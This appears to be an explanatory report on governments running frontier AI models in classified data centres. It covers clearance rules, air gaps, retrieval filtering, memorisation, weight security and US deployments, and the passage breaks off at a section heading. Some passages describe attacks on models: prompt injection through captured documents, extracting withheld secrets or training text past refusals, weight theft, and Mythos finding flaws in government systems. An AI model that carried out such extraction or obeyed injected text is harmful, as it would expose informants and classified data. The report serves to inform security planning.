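# Government data centres for classified frontier AI models in intelligence and propaganda work: what is known and what is speculative

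## What does it mean for a government to host a frontier model in a classified facility?

A government hosts a frontier model in a classified facility when it runs one of the most capable AI models on computers that hold secret information and have no connection to the public internet. Officials, soldiers and analysts can then give secret documents to the same kind of model that the public uses through an app. The United States is the best-documented case. In May 2026 its Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the War Department, announced deals with eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their AI on its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists three purposes, warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise operations" (roughly, office work), and does not mention propaganda.

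### Models and weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. US intelligence officials use nearly the same definition in their guidance, which appears in the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) and covers "any general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance". As newer models improve, a copy that was at the frontier when installed on a secret network may fall behind within months.

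A model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. Developers produce the weights by training, which means running enormous quantities of text and other data through specialised chips and adjusting the numbers a little at a time. Training a frontier model occupies a huge cluster of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model to get answers, called inference, takes far less equipment. Inference does not change the weights, so secrets that people type in do not become part of the model unless somebody trains it further on them, which is called fine-tuning.

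Hosting a frontier model is much easier than training one. A government needs a copy of the weights (or a company willing to install one), enough chips to run the model, and a facility that meets the rules for classified material.

### Secrets, rooms and networks

Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), US officials classify information by the harm they would expect from a leak. Information is Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be "serious", and Top Secret if it could be "exceptionally grave". If officials have significant doubt about which of two levels to use, they must choose the lower one.

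A person may read classified information only if they have the right level of clearance and need that information for their work, a condition known as need-to-know. Agencies put material that could expose how they gather or analyse intelligence into compartments, which are open only to people with specific approval. This material is called sensitive compartmented information. Under *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), staff may process, store, use or discuss it only in an accredited facility, known as a SCIF. The head of an intelligence agency, or their delegate, accredits the facility.

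*Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, gives the official definition of a SCIF, which covers single rooms, groups of rooms, buildings and entire installations. A data centre can therefore be a SCIF, and it must be one if its models process compartmented material.

Classified computers also need separation from outside networks, and the strictest form is the air gap. The Committee on National Security Systems (2015), which sets security rules for US national security computers, defines two systems as air-gapped if they have no physical connection and data crosses between them "only manually, under human control". Somebody can therefore still carry in a new set of weights on a disk, or carry out a finished report. Not every separation between government networks is this strict. The committee also recognises devices that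 let one person reach systems in different security zones from a single machine.

A government might host a model in a classified facility to keep its queries from a commercial provider. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, argues that ordinary cloud services expose sensitive work because the provider can see every query. It cites the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT. A contract can restrict what a provider does with queries, but the agency must still trust the provider to honour it.

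The Defense Department grades cloud services, meaning computing that customers reach over a network, on a separate scale of Impact Levels. The rules are in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025); DISA is the Defense Information Systems Agency, the department's IT agency. Three of the levels matter here:

- **Impact Level 5** covers sensitive but unclassified information, including unclassified national security systems. A model with approval for Level 5 may not handle secrets.
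- **Impact Level 6** covers information up to Secret. The provider must use dedicated machines in a building approved for classified work, physically apart from the machines of any customer outside the federal government. Users come in mainly through SIPRNet, the military's secret-level network.
- **Impact Level 7** is the usual label for top-secret systems, but it has no entry in DISA's guide, which stops at Secret.

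DISA's cloud guide once had a section on clouds "Beyond Level 6". The agency deleted it "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*, which lists changes to an older edition of the guide. The label "Level 7" is still in use, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "semi-official". So when a company announces Level 7 approval, outsiders learn roughly how secret the data is, but they cannot look up the requirements in DISA's guide as they can for Level 6.

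DISA expects a Level 6 cloud to be "an exact or close copy" of what the provider sells commercially, rebuilt on separate machines. Several agencies can share those machines, with only software keeping their data apart. The public cannot use the cloud, but users across a secret network can, so a model there may serve many offices at once.

### Analysis, influence and covert action

Intelligence analysis turns collected information into a judgement that somebody can act on. An analyst might compare satellite photographs of a port with intercepted radio calls and local newspapers to estimate whether a ship there is loading weapons.

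An influence operation is an organised effort by a state or its agents to change what a chosen audience believes or does. For example, a state's agents might pose as local parents on social media and argue against a foreign military base. Propaganda is the material such an effort puts out, and it need not be false or anonymous. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) counts even speeches and press releases as possible propaganda, and notes that propaganda can be "misleading but true". A ministry's press release about the clinics it has paid for abroad would qualify.

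American officials seldom call their own work "propaganda". The US military used to define the word neutrally but adopted a negative definition in 2010 (Aftergood, 2010). A search for "propaganda" in US military documents will probably find mostly descriptions of what adversaries do.

The US military officially calls its own propaganda work psychological operations (PSYOP). It used that name before 2010, then switched to military information support operations (MISO) until December 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth restored the old name with the Department of War's *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations* (2025). Both names refer to the same activity, and documents from the years between mostly use MISO. The U.S. Air Force's *Information-Related Capabilities* (2016) defines MISO as planned operations to influence the "emotions, motives,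 objective reasoning, and ultimately the behavior" of foreign audiences. A typical example is the 2006 leaflet drop over Afghanistan's Helmand province, pictured in DefenseScoop (2025). Some of this work is public, and U.S. Space Command's web page *Military Information Support Operations* lists the regions whose audiences the command addresses.

*Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022) explains that covert action is a legal category covering US government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad where the government intends to hide its own role. Secretly paying a foreign radio station to broadcast a script would be a small example. DeVine's historical example is the CIA's part in overthrowing Iran's elected government in 1953. The law excludes "traditional military activities", so a military influence operation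 can resemble covert action without legally being it.

DeVine also distinguishes clandestine operations, such as planting a microphone, in which the agency hides the act, from covert ones, in which the effects are visible but the agency hides the sponsor. This distinction helps explain why a state might want a classified model to write text for the public. The text has to leave the sealed network to have any effect, but the plan, the intelligence about the audience and the sponsor's name may all be secret.

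### Who owns and runs the machines

The phrase "government-run" can describe a military data centre with military staff or locked cabinets in a company's building. These arrangements differ in who owns the building, the chips and the weights, who operates the system, and who sees the logs (the records of what people asked and what came back).

The building alone is a poor guide to whether a site counts as "on-premises". DISA applies the term to any site on property under the department's direct control, including leased commercial space. Its guide gives the example of a company's equipment in a shipping container, parked beside a military data centre and connected to the military network. A cage or a row of locked cabinets inside a commercial data centre can count as "virtually on-premises" if the department's network and security controls extend to it.

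The organisation that owns the chips may also differ from the one that operates the system. DISA recognises clouds that the government owns and operates, clouds that the government owns and a contractor operates, and clouds that a company owns and operates on or off government premises. One firm's software can run on a second firm's cloud in a third firm's data centre, so hosting an AI model might involve its developer, a cloud company and the data centre's owner.

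A developer can keep the legal rights to a model while a copy of its weights is stored on machines that the developer's staff cannot access. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can technically run the model, whatever the licence allows. Some developers publish their weights, and a government can download those.

Whoever operates a system can change it or switch it off. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order on AI in US military and intelligence agencies, limits that power by requiring those agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system they depend on, or materially modify it without government approval. A company may therefore run the machines day to day without having final control over them.

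Under DISA's rules, the department owns whatever its users put into or create in the cloud, which on a plain reading includes their questions and the model's answers. The provider may not mine that data for purposes outside the contract. But unless the contract says otherwise, the provider owns the records it generates about usage, billing, capacity and malicious activity, so it may know how heavily an office uses a model.

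The table shows four typical arrangements. The entries on weights are inferred from how developers sell their models, and a particular contract could differ from the table on any row.

| | Company's public service | Company-run classified cloud | Company machines inside a government site | Wholly state-run centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Building** | Company | Company, with government security approval | Government | Government |
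| **Chips** | Company | Company, on dedicated machines | Usually company | Government |
| **Weights** | Developer | Developer owns; copy in the sealed cloud | Developer owns; copy on the site | State's own model, or a licensed or public copy |
| **Operator** | Company | Company staff with clearances | Company or contractor staff with clearances | Government staff |
| **Logs** | Company | Divided by contract | Divided by contract, with more government control | Government |

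Only the arrangement in the last column is fully government-run. The White House allows for it in NSPM-11, which lets agencies customise AI or develop it themselves where a commercial product would not suit their security or mission needs.

### Four grades of evidence

Claims on this subject range from official announcements to guesswork, and it helps to sort them into four grades.

A claim is *documented* if official or leaked papers support it. The War Department's agreements with eight companies for Level 6 and Level 7 networks are documented because the department announced them. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI separately confirmed its own part. These papers are proof only of what they contain. Breaking Defense noted that the department did not disclose any payments or when the models would arrive, and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms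 to deploy AI* (2026) found it unclear how the department would use them.

*Reported* claims rest on press accounts from officials or others with knowledge of the matter. For example, Breaking Defense wrote that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was "reportedly" using Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026, while the administration was trying to ban the company from government work.

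An *inferred* claim is a conclusion drawn from other facts. For example, the US military runs influence operations and has arranged to have frontier models on its secret networks, so someone planning such an operation has probably asked one of those models for help. That inference rests on assumptions about how people behave, and only a document or a witness would raise its grade.

A claim is *speculative* if it describes something possible for which no direct evidence exists. One example is the claim that a state has secretly trained its own frontier model. NSPM-11 permits agencies to develop AI internally, but this does not show that any agency has developed a frontier model. The memorandum also contains some evidence against this. In it, the White House told agencies to speed up procurement to close "the capability gap" between what the public and national security staff can use, which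 suggests that the staff were behind.

Secrecy makes this hard to assess, because the public would hear little whether or not a programme existed. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify intelligence activities, covert action and the capabilities of government systems for up to 25 years at a time. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, but outsiders can rarely check whether they have. The White House also ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11, so part of the AI policy is secret too.

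A lack of public evidence for a secret programme should lower an observer's estimate of the chance that it exists, by an amount that depends on how hard the programme would be to hide. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the observer starts with an estimate of 20 per cent. If such a programme would escape public notice nine times in ten, hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to about 18 per cent. If it would escape notice just one time in ten, the estimate should fall to about 2 per cent. Silence does not raise the estimate in either case, so it cannot count as a sign of a cover-up. A few analysts using a model to draft leaflets could go unnoticed for years, while a new data centre large enough to train a frontier model would be harder to hide because it would need land, chips and a great deal of electricity.

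## How is a commercial model run, and trained further, on a sealed network?

To run a commercial model on a sealed network, an agency has to copy in the weights, install the software that runs them, get the whole system accredited and connect it to secret files. After that, the system changes only when somebody brings in something new from outside. Agencies publish little about their systems, but official rules and ordinary engineering practice determine most of these steps.

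### Moving the model in

The developer encrypts the file of weights and signs it by attaching a code that only the developer's private key could have produced. Staff copy the file to a disk, scan it for malware at a transfer station and carry it to the sealed network, where they check the signature. The check fails if even one digit of the file has changed. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), stored at 8 bits each, takes up about one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Some networks take in data through a data diode, a device that physically allows signals to travel in only one direction, though a network with such a link no longer meets the strict definition of air-gapped.

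The operator also has to bring in drivers for the chips, a program that loads the weights and handles requests, a login system and a chat page. These depend on many open-source packages, any of which an attacker could have tampered with. The signature proves only that the file is the one the developer sent. If somebody had secretly trained the model to write faulty code whenever a certain phrase appeared, a malware scan would not detect it, because the altered weights would look like ordinary numbers.

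Before classified data is loaded, an official has to accept evidence that the building, machines and software meet a long list of security requirements. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, a set of proposed rules for protecting frontier AI, divides Impact Level 6 into four layers: the strictest baseline for civilian government clouds (FedRAMP High), the rules for national security systems (CNSSI 1253), an overlay for classified information, and the Defense Department's own additions (FedRAMP+). Where two layers conflict, the one listed later applies.

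Most of these requirements concern computers in general. NIST, the US standards institute, published the first draft of its threat analysis for AI data centres, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, only in July 2026. Accreditation is therefore decent evidence that a system keeps its secrets from leaking, but very weak evidence that its model gives correct answers.

Once the system is running, a user types a question, the software breaks it into tokens (fragments averaging about three-quarters of an English word), and the chips produce the answer one token at a time. Anything else the user can do depends on what the operator has connected to the model. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official complained of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, call the model from other programs or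 use it inside an email inbox. The official said that 20 minutes' work with a paid chatbot at home took four hours on government systems. Other users may have been able to build agents, since the platform's own staff were training sailors to do so in July 2026. Such connections are probably harder still to make on a sealed network, because every program the model is to use must also be brought onto that network.

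### Secret files and clearances

The model contains nothing from the agency's files when it arrives. These are usually supplied through retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. Engineers first split the agency's documents into passages and store each one with its classification and compartment. For each question, the search program looks up the user's clearances and searches only the passages the user may read.

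Suppose two analysts use a model with the same weights to ask what a ship is carrying. The files include a Secret report based on satellite photographs and a Top Secret report from an informant on the dock. The analyst cleared only to Secret gets an answer based on the photographs, while the one with the right clearance and compartment access gets an answer based on both reports.

The filter has to remove reports the user isn't cleared to see before the model reads them. If the model received a report identifying an informant, along with an instruction not to reveal the informant, a cleverly worded question might still draw out the identity. The filter also depends on correct labels, and an old report filed under the wrong compartment will turn up in answers to people who aren't cleared for it. Facts can also be more sensitive together than apart. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify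 a compilation of individually unclassified items if the combination reveals something new, and a model that summarises forty reports in a minute routinely produces such combinations. Documents taken from an adversary may also contain text written to steer the model, such as an instruction to leave out a particular name.

Sorting data by clearance automatically is still a goal for parts of the US military. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Air Force's AI strategy prioritises automated "multi-level security", in which one system holds data at several classification levels and shows each user only the data they are permitted to see.

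A well-run system also logs every exchange, including the passages the search returned. Security staff can use the log to catch an employee who keeps asking about cases outside their job. But the log collects secrets from every office that uses the model, so it needs at least as much protection as the most sensitive item in it.

### Updates by hand, and what the agency gives up

Every update takes the same route as the first delivery, and then someone has to test and install it. Installing updates is risky on a network that people depend on. In November 2026 NSANet, a classified network of the National Security Agency, went down. *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported no immediate signs of a cyberattack and a possible link to a series of software upgrades. Later that week the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, connected the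 outage to patching PHP, a common piece of web software (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*). Operators of a sealed AI system also have to choose between leaving a known flaw unpatched and risking a failure by patching it.

Replacing one model with another takes longer. Early in 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over contract terms and ordered its classified systems moved to other companies' models. Vincent reports that in September Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work had moved. The change had therefore taken more than half a year, even with the department's full backing. Michael also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, since any developer can fall behind.

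A model on a sealed network is harder for its developer to monitor, fix and update than a public one. The developer of a public chatbot can watch for misuse across all its customers, and might notice someone trying to write malware and close their account. On a sealed network, the developer sees none of this unless the agency shares its logs or the contract places cleared company staff inside. If somebody finds a phrase that makes a model ignore its safety training, the developer can correct the public version within hours, but the sealed copy keeps the flaw until the next delivery. The sealed copy also usually lags behind the public one, because each new release has to be transferred and tested.

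A copy that never changes is at least easier to test, and the agency knows that the model stays the same from day to day. The agency can still be ordered to stop using it. Parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026 after the White House restricted it, as DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). This does not show that Anthropic could access a sealed network, since an agency can switch off its own copy when told to.

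### How much hardware would 10,000 analysts need?

This example assumes that 10,000 analysts use the same one-terabyte model. The chips' fast memory must hold all the weights, with room left mainly for temporary data on each conversation in progress. The table compares two Nvidia products, using the company's published figures for memory and approximate figures for power.

| | One server (DGX B200, 8 chips) | One Grace Blackwell rack (GB200 NVL72, 72 chips) |
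|---|---|---|
| **Fast memory** | 1.4 TB | 13.4 TB |
| **Left after loading the weights** | 0.4 TB | 12.4 TB |
| **Long conversations at once, at 10 GB each (assumed)** | about 40 | about 1,240 |
| **Power at full load** | about 14 kW | about 120 kW |
| **Cooling** | Air | Mostly liquid |

A single server can therefore run the model, but only for a small office. A previous-generation server, with eight H100 chips and 640 gigabytes of memory, could hold the model only if engineers compressed it to about 4 bits per parameter.

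Now suppose each analyst asks 50 questions a day and gets answers of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words. That makes a billion tokens a day:

10,000 × 50 × 2,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 11,600 tokens a second

If the model writes 50 tokens a second for each user, an answer takes 40 seconds and about 230 answers are in progress at any moment. But analysts keep office hours, and if all the questions fall within eight hours, the total rate rises to about 34,700 tokens a second, with about 700 answers in progress.

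A rack's token output depends heavily on the model's design and on how many requests the software processes together. At an assumed rate of 1,000 tokens a second per chip, or 72,000 per rack, the whole workforce needs about half a rack during office hours. A cautious agency would buy a second rack in case the first one failed. If each question comes with 20,000 tokens of retrieved documents, the model also has to process ten times as much text as it generates. Chips process input much faster than they generate output, because they can handle a whole passage in parallel, but a heavy input load could still require more than one rack.

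Agents need much more hardware, because an agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, for example by searching a database, reading the results, writing a short program and checking its output. If each of those 50 daily questions becomes a task of 100 steps, and each step produces 2,000 tokens, the average rises to about 1.16 million tokens a second. That takes 16 racks running day and night, or 48 if everybody wants results during the same eight hours. The 16 racks would draw about 1.9 megawatts and the 48 about 5.8 megawatts, not counting cooling. At an average of 1.2 kilowatts per household, 5.8 megawatts would supply nearly 5,000 American homes.

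An agency could therefore fit a chat service into one room, but a workforce that delegates to agents needs something closer to a data centre. Even a single rack needs an unusual room. Ordinary server rooms are designed for perhaps 10 or 15 kilowatts per cabinet, and fans cannot practically remove 120 kilowatts of heat, so pipes have to bring coolant to metal plates on the chips. In a SCIF, security staff must approve each opening where a pipe passes through the outer wall. Old secure buildings may lack the power supply, the plumbing or both. This, together with the shortage of chips, gives agencies a reason to rent space in a company's classified cloud.

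### Training on classified data

Retrieval lets a model use classified documents without being trained on them. In March 2026 the Pentagon was also discussing letting companies such as OpenAI or xAI train military versions of their models on classified material, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The training would take place in accredited data centres that hold both a copy of the model and the data. The department would still own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with clearance. Officials wanted to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the trained models performed.

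The plan counts as reported because its only source is one unnamed defence official. The "military-tuned" models Vincent wrote about in September were on GenAI.mil, which is unclassified, so they are not evidence that anyone has trained a model on classified data.

During fine-tuning, the training program feeds the model a document, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual token more likely. After many documents, what the model learned from any single report is spread across billions of weights, mixed with what it learned from everything else. In retrieval, the report stays in a file. If an informant is exposed, staff can delete the file and the next answer won't use it. To remove the report reliably from a fine-tuned model, they would have to go back to an earlier copy of the weights and repeat the training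 without it.

Because of the same scattering, developers can't sort a model's knowledge by clearance. A model calculates the probability of the next token only from its weights and the text it is given, not from the user's clearance. No separate block of weights holds the Top Secret material, so software can't switch it off. Developers can train the model to refuse certain questions, but people regularly find ways around refusals. The safe rule is to classify the whole model at the level of the most sensitive document in its training data and to give access only to people cleared for every compartment involved, which might exclude almost everyone if the model is broadly trained.

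Retrieval supplies facts but is poor at teaching skills, so there is still a reason to train the model. A model trained on thousands of radar images with expert notes may learn to interpret new ones, and a model trained on intercepted messages may learn a militia's slang. It would be sensible to train on material that teaches such skills and keep names, places and dates in searchable files, but intelligence reports contain both, often in the same sentence.

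### What models memorise

Researchers have repeatedly got models to reproduce training text word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues gave models the opening of passages from their training data and checked whether they completed them exactly. A six-billion-parameter model had memorised at least 1 per cent of its training set. Memorisation rose with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appeared and the length of the prompt. All three factors would increase the risk for an intelligence agency, because it would use a very large model, its reports repeat the same names, and its staff can paste in long extracts.

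Safety training hides memorised text without removing it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to print other text, some of it straight from its training data. For about $200, the researchers collected more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) got past Claude 3.7 Sonnet's refusals and recovered about 96 per cent of a Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word. The same approach recovered only 4 per cent of the novel from GPT-4.1.

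*How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates that a language model can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on training hundreds of small models on data that included random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. If that rate held for a trillion parameters, a model could memorize about 450 gigabytes, while a million pages of reports at 3 kilobytes each come to 3 gigabytes. The 450 gigabytes is an upper limit and probably a generous one. The largest models in the study had about 1.5 billion parameters, and a commercial model has already used much of its capacity on its original training data.

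None of these experiments used classified files, and a famous novel appears on the internet far more often than an agent's report appears in an archive. The facts most likely to leak are therefore those that recur across many reports. A detail that occurs once is less likely to leak, but fine-tuning often goes through a small collection several times, which also repeats the detail.

### Remedies and their price

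The most reliable way to keep compartments separate is to train a model for each one and open it only to people with access to that compartment. Because people hold different combinations of compartments, each combination would need its own model. Ten compartments allow 1,023 combinations, so at one terabyte per model a full set would take up about a petabyte, and each model would need its own chips while in use. Engineers can reduce these demands by leaving the main weights unchanged and training a small add-on for each compartment, often less than a hundredth of the model's size. The system then loads only the add-ons that a user is cleared for. But add-ons trained separately may not work well together, and analysts with access to several compartments often have to connect information across them.

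A cheaper option is for staff or software to strip names and other identifying details from the documents before training, though this misses some secrets and removes some useful information. Filtering the model's answers protects less well. Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that blocked every exact copy of training text, but the model still leaked the content when users asked for it in a slightly altered style.

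Differential privacy mathematically guarantees that including or leaving out one training example changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance for failure. To achieve this, the training program limits how far any one example can move the weights and then adds random noise. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in 2025, this way from the start, with ε at about 2, which makes the factor about 7. Google's tests detected no memorised text, but the model performed roughly as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. Fine-tuning this way reduces performance less. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu and colleagues, 2022), a privately fine-tuned model scored 87.8 per cent on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, against 90.2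 per cent without the privacy protection. However, ε was 6.7, which makes the factor about 800.

The guarantee also covers only one example at a time. If ten reports name the same informant, an ε of 2 becomes 20 for that name and the factor grows to nearly 500 million, so the guarantee no longer protects the informant. Agencies could treat all ten reports as one example, but they would have to know in advance which reports belong together. Where the method works, it also stops the model from learning anything that appears only once, which may be what an analyst wants. Retrieval looks better for most purposes, with fine-tuning reserved for narrow skills and small groups of users.

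### Protecting the weights themselves

An accredited network protects the government's secrets, but the model's weights are also worth stealing, particularly after training on secret material. AI security researchers grade the protection of weights on a separate scale. In a 2024 report for RAND, a US research institute, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels by the type of attacker each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should stop the routine operations of leading state hacking agencies, and Level 5 should stop those agencies' top-priority operations. The report describes 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

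Impact Level 6 does not correspond to any of these security levels. The *SL5 Control Catalog* starts from Level 6 and adds controls to reach Security Level 5, the top level. This suggests that a network fit for military secrets needs more protection before it can hold a frontier model securely against the best attackers. The standard for Security Level 5 is still being developed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes more than 50 participants working on it, including AI developers and national security officials. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposed a design for a purpose-built site that splits the system into strictly separate parts and links them through one-way data diodes.

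An air gap stops remote attackers from logging in and software inside from sending data out. It does much less against people and objects that cross it. In 2008 a flash drive carried malicious code onto the US military's classified networks, as Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn disclosed two years later. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists, among other attack routes, digital access to air-gapped networks, signals that leak from equipment, tampering in the AI supply chain, and forgotten copies of data in less secure places. An authorised user with a copying device is a threat on any network. A user could also save many of the model's answers and train a cheaper model to imitate it, without access to the weights.

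One proposed defence relies on the size of the model's weights. Engineers can keep the weights in an inner enclosure whose outgoing link is too slow to copy them out quickly. In the example of the 10,000 analysts, all the answers together average about 46 kilobytes a second, at four bytes per token. If the link were capped at that rate, a thief using all of it would need about 250 days to copy out one terabyte, and the analysts would notice on the first day that their answers had stopped. A link fast enough for office-hours demand or for agents would protect less. The cap would not prevent the theft of a report, which is only a few kilobytes long.

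### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

In June 2026 many people read that an AI model had broken into nearly all of America's classified systems within hours. The claim goes back to an open Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June. The official hearing page, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists four witnesses, one from an industry association and three from research organisations. None came from the NSA or any other government agency.

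Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks ...". KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press story, reports that Warner attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. The official page has no transcript, so the wording comes from press quotations of the webcast. The public has the claim second-hand from Warner, who was arguing at the time for compulsory testing of new models.

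The Economist quoted the remark a few days later, and social media posts then presented it as confirmation from the NSA. Tom's Hardware changed "our" systems to the NSA's in its headline, *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems*. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, then said that reading the quotation literally would be a mistake and that the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

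Later in June an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more modest version. The official said that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together and that the model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Accounts differ on what the model was attacking. Straight Arrow writes that the NSA reportedly probed its own classified networks, while Virtual Uncle's *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America*, a newsletter article that gives no source for the point, describes the targets as replicas. It is well supported that Mythos quickly found flaws in sensitive government systems during an authorised test, but the claim that it broke into almost all of them still rests on one senator's account of a conversation.

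IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) collected doubts from security specialists who advise the firm. Adrian Sanabria said all the evidence so far showed that Mythos needed an expert's direction to find significant flaws. That was a fair reading in June, but it concerned only one model, and newer models may need less help. Jake Williams made the more lasting point that an attacker has to get onto a classified network before exploiting anything there.

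Williams's point is reassuring about attackers outside the network, but a model that an agency has installed is already inside. If that model runs as an agent with access to other systems, it has already passed the obstacle Williams had in mind. A third specialist, Aaron Turner, advised operators of classified networks to divide them further and isolate systems they cannot update quickly. The same advice applies to the machines around a hosted model, because they also cannot be updated until someone carries in the patches.

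## What has the United States built, bought and announced?

The public record starts in May 2024, when Microsoft switched on a version of GPT-4 that runs without an internet connection for US intelligence agencies. Since then, other developers have put models on classified machines, the Pentagon has signed agreements with eight companies, and the White House has ordered a plan for new high-security computing sites. Private companies run most of the publicly known hosting. The main exceptions are a supercomputer at a nuclear weapons laboratory and a $29.5 billion Pentagon plan for government-owned data centres, which Congress had not yet funded by late November 2026.

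### The first installations, 2024 and 2025

US intelligence agencies were paying companies to run classified computer systems before they began using language models on such systems. The CIA signed a contract worth about $600 million with Amazon in 2013, and Amazon has run a top-secret cloud for the agencies since 2014.

*Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) reports that Microsoft spent 18 months on its system, including overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, said that about 10,000 people could in theory access the model, over a network open only to the US government, and that the model did not learn from the files it read. He also called it the first major language model to run fully apart from the internet. Outsiders can't verify this claim, because an agency could have secretly downloaded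 a model with public weights earlier.

In May 2024 the system was running, but the intelligence community had not yet tested and accredited it for routine use. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not immediately respond to Manson's questions. Microsoft's account is good evidence that the installation existed, but it does not show what analysts later did with it.

In November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Anthropic's Claude models on classified networks. Anthropic supplied the models, Palantir the data-analysis software that staff used to reach them, and Amazon the cloud. Palantir's part was approved for Impact Level 6. The announcement did not name the agencies that had signed up.

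OpenAI's first well-documented classified installation was at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons. In January 2025, the company agreed to put one of its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer for researchers at Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network later that year. The federal government owns the site and the supercomputer, and a contractor, Triad National Security, runs the laboratory for the Energy Department. OpenAI keeps its rights to the model. The stated purposes were scientific research and nuclear security, and there is no public evidence that anyone uses the installation for intelligence analysis.

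Anthropic followed in June 2025 with Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security customers. The company said agencies were already using them, that the models refused less often when given classified material, and that they were better at reading intelligence documents and important foreign languages. It did not say whose machines the models ran on. Amazon's classified cloud is the most likely host, given the 2024 arrangement, but that is an inference.

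In November 2025 Amazon announced by far the largest building programme. It said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers, starting in 2026, and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity. That is more than 200 times the 5.8 megawatts that 10,000 analysts with AI agents needed in the worked example above. But the programme also covers Amazon's unclassified government cloud, and Amazon has not published how much of the money or capacity will go to its secret and top-secret clouds.

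### Eight companies and two networks

By spring 2026 the Pentagon wanted several suppliers at once. Its May agreements cover eight companies, only some of which develop frontier models. OpenAI and Google do, as does SpaceX through its AI business, xAI. Reflection is a start-up that works on models with public weights. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle mainly provide cloud computing, and Nvidia designs chips.

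The War Department said that all eight would provide resources to deploy their products at both Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. This promise of future deployment does not show that a given model was in use on a top-secret network on a given day. The department also reported that 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil within five months and had set up hundreds of thousands of agents there. GenAI.mil is unclassified, so those figures do not measure classified use.

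OpenAI's contract with the Defense Department did not cover the NSA in May 2026, even though the NSA is part of the department. OpenAI needed a separate deal before the agency could use its models. Anthropic was not on the list because of its dispute with the Pentagon.

### The chip shortage and the $9 billion request

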